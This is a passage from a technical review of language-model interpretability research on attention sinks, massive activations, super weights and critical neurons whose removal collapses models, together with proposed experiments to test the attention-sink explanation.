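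Gating also lowered perplexity. In the mixture-of-experts model, after 400 billion tokens of training, it reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding extra attention heads with the same number of parameters reduced it only to 5.95. In the dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered it less, from 6.18 to 6.13. Gated models also had fewer loss spikes and could train at a learning rate that made the standard model diverge. On a test of texts longer than those in training, they scored more than 10 points higher.

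Sun, Canziani and colleagues also measured the large channels. In their 7-billion-parameter model, adding one gate per head lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. With a learned gate that didn't depend on the input, 41.3% of heads still had sinks and the largest activation was 1,884. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three models, so losing the sinks probably isn't what produced the gains that Qiu and colleagues report. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between two linear ones, and to the model's ability to use the gate to switch off parts of a head's output for particular tokens.

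## Neurons whose removal breaks a model, and whether the attention sink explains them

Setting three units to zero can reduce a language model with 72 billion parameters to gibberish. Some of the most damaging units to remove write to the same large channels that accompany the attention sink, so they may matter because the sink depends on them. Experiments on finished models support parts of that explanation, but in Pythia-410M, removing the large channels ruins the predictions and leaves the sink in place.

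### Three to forty-five critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 finished models for the fewest neurons whose removal destroys the model. They took a passage of 30 tokens, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and scored each neuron s by how much its activation changed:

score(s) = average of |a_s(clean) − a_s(noisy)|

They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen tenfold. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a rise of 2.3 nats.)

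| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The largest perplexities reflect how confidently a broken model predicts wrong tokens rather than how much ability it has lost. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about that number. The masked Llama model does worse because it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. It answers simple questions with rows of backslashes.

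Most of the critical neurons are in the MLP down-projections of the first and last layers. The down-projection is the matrix that turns the hidden neurons' activations into the MLP's output. Qin and colleagues don't define "neuron" clearly, but they probably mean one coordinate of that output, which is what one layer's MLP adds to one channel. The score uses the absolute change in activation, so it favours coordinates with very large values, including those that create massive activations.

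Performance collapses suddenly as critical neurons are removed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing any one of the four critical neurons raises perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raises it to 1.6 million. The increases in loss from removing each neuron separately add up to 0.09 nats, while removing all four together increases loss by 11.4 nats. The search for these neurons stops once the damage is large enough, which partly explains the jump at the last one. The results for every subset are better evidence than this jump that the neurons are redundant.

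Normalisation could produce this pattern. Suppose three units each add 100 to one channel at the first token, and all the other channels together have length 10. The large channel makes up over 99% of the vector's length, even after removing one or two of the units, so the normalised vector hardly changes. Removing all three takes the channel to zero, which changes the normalised vector completely.

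Vision-language models can break in the same way. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) had to remove only five neurons in the MLP's gate matrix to break LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 1,200 to 10,600 to break InstructBLIP, depending on the object in the images. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient, so some of the gap may come from the different ranking methods. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in their largest models.

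### Super weights

Removing a single weight can break a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one weight of Llama-7B to zero cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than this one, cut accuracy only to 69.2%. Most of the models they examined have one to three of these "super weights", all in down-projections and mostly in early layers.

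A super weight connects one hidden neuron to one channel. The neuron's activation is already large, and the weight amplifies it into a massive activation. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection spike. The positions of the input and output spikes identify the neuron and the channel, respectively.

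One prompt is a small sample, so *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tested OLMo-1B on 1,000 texts. Nine weight positions, spread over layers 1 to 12, produced the largest spikes on every text. The next most consistent position did so on only 63% of them. But a weight can reliably produce spikes without being critical, and Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for the OLMo-1B release they tested.

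Subramanian and colleagues removed known super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, and this had no measurable effect. They conclude that not every model is this vulnerable. The choice of weights seems a likelier explanation, because Qin and colleagues found between 4 and 11 critical neurons in one of those five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and in the instruction-tuned versions of two others, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

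The counterparts in mixture-of-experts models are called "super experts". According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B severely impairs the model, and removing super experts makes the attention sink collapse. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect of these experts to the super weights they contain and compares the experts to the one MLP layer that creates massive activations in a dense model.

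### What is known of their formation

The critical-neuron, super-weight and vision-language studies all ablated finished models, so they don't show when these units appear. They do show that the units survive later training. Removing the three critical neurons of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also breaks its base model, and super weights stay at the same coordinates after instruction tuning.

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fits a curve to the middle 80% of the weight sizes in each matrix. In the MLPs of 12 finished models, the curve's shape is almost the same as for random initial weights. During training, isolated weights at the extreme end separate from the rest while the bulk of the distribution keeps its shape, so these weights seem to grow individually rather than as part of a general widening. But large weights aren't necessarily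 critical, and only ablating them at successive checkpoints would show when the model came to depend on them.

OLMo would suit that experiment because its checkpoints are public and Yu and colleagues give the coordinates of the weights for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Researchers could set those weights to zero at each checkpoint and plot the damage beside the strength of the attention sink.

### Seven tests of the sink explanation

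The attention-sink explanation is that the unit creates a large value at the sink token, that this value makes attention heads send spare attention there, and that the model fails when they don't. Each of these three claims could be true while another is false.

| Test | Supports the sink explanation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the unit write? | To the large channels, at the sink token | To other channels |
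| Where does ablation hurt? | Removing the unit at the sink token alone does the damage | Removing it at other tokens does most of the damage |
| Does restoring the large activation help? | The sink and the loss both recover | The damage remains |
| Does the mean work as well as zero? | The unit's average at the sink token does no harm | It does as much harm as zero |
| Do equally large channels matter as much? | Equally large values that support no sink do little harm | They do the same harm |
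| Which appears first in training? | Removal becomes harmful once there is a sink to lose | Removal is already harmful before any sink exists |
| Do such units form without sinks? | No small set breaks a sink-free model | A small set still does |

### Where the units write and where removal hurts

Super weights pass the first test because each writes to the channel that carries the massive activation, which appears immediately after the layer containing the weight. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects neuron 7,890 to channel 2,533. Li and colleagues found the same "super neuron" and channel by tracing the sink backwards. OLMo-7B's four super weights are in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, and all write to channel 269.

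The attention sink might explain critical neurons too, but Qin and colleagues leave that connection to future work. The neurons' position in the outer layers would fit this explanation. *House of Cards* (2024) notes that massive activations emerge after several early layers and shrink near the last one, so early critical neurons could be adding the large values and late ones removing them.

A neuron's share of a large channel's value at the sink token is a better measure than whether the neuron writes to that channel, because many neurons write a little to every channel.

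The second test removes the unit only at the sink token, then only at all the other tokens. Zeroing just LLaMA2-7B's four massive values, which badly hurt the model, came close to this. When the sink is the first token, removing the unit there can affect later predictions only through the attention heads. But the heads may need information stored at that token as well as a place to send attention. Researchers can check this by holding every attention weight at its normal value while removing the unit. If the loss still rises, the model has lost something besides the sink's ability to attract attention. Full stops can also act as sinks, so removing the unit only at the first token may miss part of the effect.

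### Restoring, averaging and matching

For the third test, Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight and put the large activation back at the layer where it first appears.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without it, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

They conclude that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost quality, measured by benchmark accuracy. Measured by loss, it recovers only about 10%. The accuracy figure includes two benchmarks that return to exactly their original scores, 56.93% and 70.01%, which is surprising because the other five recover much less. Without those two, the accuracy recovery is about 31%.

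This result suggests that the large activation isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive. The super weight acts at every token, so the experiment may have restored too few of the values it affects. Measuring attention as well as accuracy would show whether the sink had returned.

The fourth test must use the unit's average activation at the sink token. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1,000 at the first of 500 tokens and zero at the rest. Its average over the whole text is 2, so mean ablation with that average would remove 99.8% of the activation at the first token and look just like zero ablation. LLaMA2-7B works normally when its massive activations are fixed at their averages, so it needs a constant value from them, which could serve the sink or something else.

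Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by several factors. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where normal perplexity is 5.5, they found:

| Factor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3.9 million | 25.8 |

The small effect of halving fits the normalisation example, since a very large channel still dominates at half its size. The mild effect of reversing the sign is harder to explain. If queries match a key built from that channel, reversing it should direct attention away from the first token and destroy the sink about as thoroughly as zeroing does. Perhaps the model depends on the first token's vector being long, regardless of its direction, or these neurons don't support the sink in such a simple way. Measuring attention at each scaling factor would help decide between these explanations.

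The same paper reports that masking left "RMSNorm values" exactly unchanged in every layer. Removing neurons should change later activations at least slightly, so this result suggests that the measurement captured fixed weights instead. If so, it isn't evidence against the sink explanation, which predicts that masking removes a massive activation and so changes the length of the residual vector.

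The 7,000 large weights that Yu and colleagues removed are a control for the fifth test, but they match the super weight in size, not in the size of the activations they produce. Matching activations is harder because finished Pythia models have no other channels with similarly large activations. A second large channel at the sink token would be a poor control because it may support the same sink. A large activation at a token that receives little attention would be better.

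### Damage without losing the sink

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) directly tested the link between large channels and the attention sink by clamping the three largest channels to zero or to their median before and after every layer.

| Model | Attention to the first token, before and after | Loss in nats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
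| GPT-2 | 0.547, 0.550 | 3.8, 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640, 0.713 | 3.4, 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675, 0.049 | 3.2, 14.1 |

Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18 nats. In Llama 3 8B, the result of clamping the large channels matches the sink explanation's prediction. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, clamping them raised the loss by 4.5 and 5.8 nats, although the first token received as much attention as before. Either the large channels do something else in these two models, or the sink stopped working without losing attention. The second could happen if clamping enlarged the first token's value vector, which a useful sink keeps close to zero. Heads would then still attend to the first token but would add noise to the residual stream. Comparing the heads' outputs before and after clamping would test this.

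Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses a different form of normalisation and encodes token positions differently. But the three models also vary in size and training data, so comparing them can't show that architecture is the cause. The experiment used eight sequences and clamped each channel at every token, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the first token.

The Pythia result also seems to conflict with that of McClendon and colleagues, who removed the same three channels and saw attention to the sink fall by 0.08. They used the checkpoint at step 16,000, while Li used the finished model. The sink may have stopped depending on those channels during the remaining 89% of training, or the two ways of removing them may have different effects. Running the same method on both checkpoints would distinguish between these explanations.

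Trained models seem to need the sink itself. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that completely removing it always hurt performance, but moderately weakening it improved results.

### Order of appearance and models without sinks

The sixth test requires checkpoints. In Pythia-410M, the three largest channels take the top ranks at about step 4,000. Li measured a related property, how strongly sink heads damp differences between tokens, at 13 checkpoints of the same model and found that it reached half its final strength at the same step. In 95% of the heads with this damping, the sink pattern formed before the damping or at the same time. This shows when the sink and one of its effects developed, but not when the model began to depend on particular units.

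In trained GPT-2 and Pythia-410M models, massive activations appear one or two layers before the attention sink, and in trained Llama 3 8B they appear in the same layer. This order across layers doesn't show which formed first during training. Even if the sink formed before the critical units, the attention-sink explanation could still hold, because the sink could come to rely on them later. The explanation would be refuted if removing the units was catastrophic before any sink existed.

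Sink-free models exist for the seventh test, but researchers still need to search them for critical units. In Li and colleagues' small models, normalising each head's output suppressed the sink and cut the ratio of the first token's largest channel to its average channel from 83 to 34. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes Softpick, an attention function that removes both sinks and massive activations. Neither result shows whether removing a few units would still break the model. Running Qin and colleagues' search on a gated-attention model and on a matching model with ordinary attention would show this.

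The result could still mislead, because a change that removes sinks usually alters other things too. If the critical units disappeared, the cause could be the loss of massive activations rather than the loss of sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that keep their sinks but have much smaller massive activations, and these would make a good third comparison.

### A hypothetical case

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, and setting neuron N in layer 3 to zero raises the loss to 9.0.

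1. N supplies 80% of the largest channel's value at the first token, so it passes the first test.
2. Removing N at the first token alone raises the loss by 5.7 nats, and removing it everywhere else raises it by 0.1. With attention weights held at their normal values, removal at the first token costs only 0.4. Most of the damage therefore comes from changes in where the heads attend.
3. Putting the large value back brings the loss down to 3.4 and restores the sink, a recovery of 93%.
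4. N's average at the first token costs 0.02 nats. Its average over the whole text costs 5.9, which would have been misleading on its own.
5. A value of the same size at a rarely attended comma costs 0.1 nats to remove.
6. The sink appears at step 1,000, but removing N does no harm until step 5,000. N can't have created the original sink and must have taken over its upkeep.
7. In a version trained with gated attention, removing the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons doesn't cause a collapse.

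The sink would then explain why the finished model needs N, but not why N, rather than another neuron, came to support the sink. If step 3 had left the loss at 8.5, the sink would not have explained most of the damage, despite the good result in step 1.

### Token frequency and byte boundaries

Two other explanations are possible. A unit might matter because it adjusts the probability of common tokens, whatever the text is about. Or it might handle characters that the tokenizer has split into several bytes, as some persistent features in Pythia-160M appear to do. The same tests separate these explanations from the sink:

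| Test | If the unit adjusts for token frequency | If it handles split characters |
|---|---|---|
| Where it writes | Directions that raise or lower common tokens | Directions used to complete a character |
| Where ablation hurts | At most tokens | At and just after split characters |
| Restoring the large activation | Little help | Little help |
| Mean instead of zero | Little harm, if the adjustment is constant | Harm, because the unit must switch on and off |
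| Equally large control channels | Little harm, unless they also affect common tokens | Little harm on text with split characters |
| First appearance | Early, as the model learns token counts | As it learns to complete characters |
| Training without sinks | The unit still forms | The unit still forms |

Some evidence seems to favour token frequency over the attention sink as the explanation. When Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, the probability of "the" doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the altered model's top choice was "the", at 9%. However, a model that can no longer use the context does best by predicting common words, so losing the sink could cause the same shift. A fairer test would add a fixed correction to each token's logit. If that repaired most of the damage, the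 super weight would mainly be adjusting for frequency. The rows of backslashes from the masked Llama model also fit the frequency explanation poorly, since backslashes aren't common in ordinary text.

Split characters can't explain the critical neurons in general. Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with texts in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish, and removing them ruins the model's answer to a plain English question about the capital of France. The byte-level features in Pythia-160M may also be active at the first token, and the second test would help show whether their importance comes from the sink. It probably would if, on English text without split characters, removing the features only at the first token raised the loss sharply and removing them at all other tokens hardly raised it.
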